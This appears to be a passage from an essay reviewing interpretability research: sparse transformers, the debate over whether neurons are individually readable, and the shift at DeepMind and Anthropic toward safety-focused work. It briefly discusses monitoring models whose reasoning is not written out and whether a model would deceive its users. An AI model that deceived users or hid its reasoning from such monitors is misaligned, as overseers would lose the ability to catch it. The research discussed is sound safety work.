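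The circuit has nine connections. A reader can follow all of them, so this analysis goes down to single multiplications, unlike the analysis of GPT-2's name circuit. The components in the nine-connection circuit have 41 connections in total, so the other 32 can serve other tasks.

A circuit for nested lists determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It estimates the depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. A nested list with two open brackets in 40 tokens therefore gives a weaker signal (0.05) than a flat list with one in 10 tokens (0.1). This led to the prediction that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it does. Ordinary transformers of similar ability fail in the same way. The small transformer that Huang and colleagues decompiled avoids the problem by comparing the brackets with the start marker.

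Readable weights also appear outside a few chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be understood individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

This method requires training a new model, and sparse models are extremely inefficient to train. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. An explanation of a sparse model also covers only that model. To get around this, the team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translations between their activations at each layer, but the results are preliminary. The sparse model in such a pair also carries the same risk as other replacement models.

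### Whether neurons were readable all along

In 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October, was the most widely read argument. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the car and dog neurons that researchers first presented as an example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks the researchers misread that example. The car feature seemed to be spread over dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but no later neuron does.

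Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if we count positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Better tools account for some of the change. For example, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs until researchers noticed that it often predicted the word "boat". They had missed this because their tool examined only earlier text.

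On this view, many apparent mixtures result from gradual growth. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list would find it arbitrary. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by studying what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it raises the score of "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Describing a neuron by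 its contribution fits Cummins' account better than listing the inputs that activate it, which is closer to the tuning curves from the microprocessor.

Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

Other results support using neurons as parts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations built from neurons need no more parts than those built from learned features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) disabled the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model at every step, and the model's loss rose by only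 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

The Qwen model in that test is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons and leaves the others idle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two other mixtures of experts, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model assigns tokens to groups of neurons.

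This criticism does not refute Cammarata, who was talking about what each neuron does, not how many a model needs. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linda Linsefors, who worked on the parameter decomposition, suggests a way to reconcile some of the evidence. She expects something like superposition in the lists of numbers that the layers share but not in the neurons, partly because the decomposition found fewer working parts in the feed-forward networks than there are neurons.

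If most neurons are readable, researchers have plenty of subfunctions and can avoid many of the problems with learned imitations. But a functional analysis must also show how the subfunctions are organised. An explanation that names 286,000 neurons for one token, even with a correct label for each, is as hard to use as the sixteen-million-line program for finding the most frequent letter. Researchers would still have to group the neurons into larger steps, as Wang's team did with heads.

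### Moving away from full explanation

Some of the largest research teams no longer have complete explanation as their main goal. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced that the team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems. Neel Nanda had also led the analysis of modular addition, so he did not think such explanations were impossible.

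Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what a model is doing. Anthropic also has to investigate cases in which its models have misbehaved, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking".

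The other part is that a complete account has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have advanced faster. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Like Cummins' tide tables, these translations can be useful without explaining what they describe. For example, a translation can indicate that a model is considering a certain plan without showing how the model arrived at it.

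Not everyone agrees with the change. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by one of the researchers behind the sparse transformers, argues that work toward full understanding keeps producing simpler and more faithful circuits, and that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what a model is really doing.

The decisions of two companies are weak evidence about whether full explanation is possible, since a team under pressure may drop a project that would have succeeded in ten years. They are better evidence about the present, because these teams had more access to large models than almost anyone else and judged that other work would produce results sooner.

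### Whether the right parts depend on the question

A pluralist would say that the right way to divide a model depends on what someone wants to know, so heads, neurons and pieces of weight matrices can all count as parts. Cummins' definition allows this. Heads explain fairly well why GPT-2 prefers "Mary" to "John". Parts made of weights are helpful for changing one behaviour by editing the weights. Someone who only wants to detect harmful text can use single neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons generally do this better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

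Under pluralism, experiments can still show that a division is a wrong or incomplete answer to the chosen question. For example, the discovery of backup heads showed that the first version of the name circuit was incomplete.

A more serious objection is that the separate answers may not combine into one account of the model. If one study divides GPT-2 into heads to explain names, and another divides it into neurons to explain facts, nobody can tell from the two accounts how the skills interact, or whether repairing one will damage the other. This is partly why Bushnaq and colleagues require their parts to survive so many combinations of ablations. They want explanations of single inputs to combine into an account of the whole model, so every explanation must use the same parts. They call such parts strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but concede in a footnote that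 this assumes networks outside toy examples have such mechanisms.

*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the main problem is defining where one circuit ends and another begins. Researchers often talk about circuits as though these boundaries were clear and leave the exact definition for later, but theories about how circuits form during training make very different predictions depending on that definition.

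The pluralist can answer that nobody has shown that a single best division exists, and that biologists and programmers manage without one. This seems right for narrow questions, such as how a model picks a name or closes a string, but it is less satisfying for some of the questions that matter most for safety. Whether a model would ever deceive its users, for example, depends on everything the model might do. We cannot settle that by studying circuits for chosen tasks, even if each circuit is faithful, unless we also have some reason to think that nothing important lies outside them.
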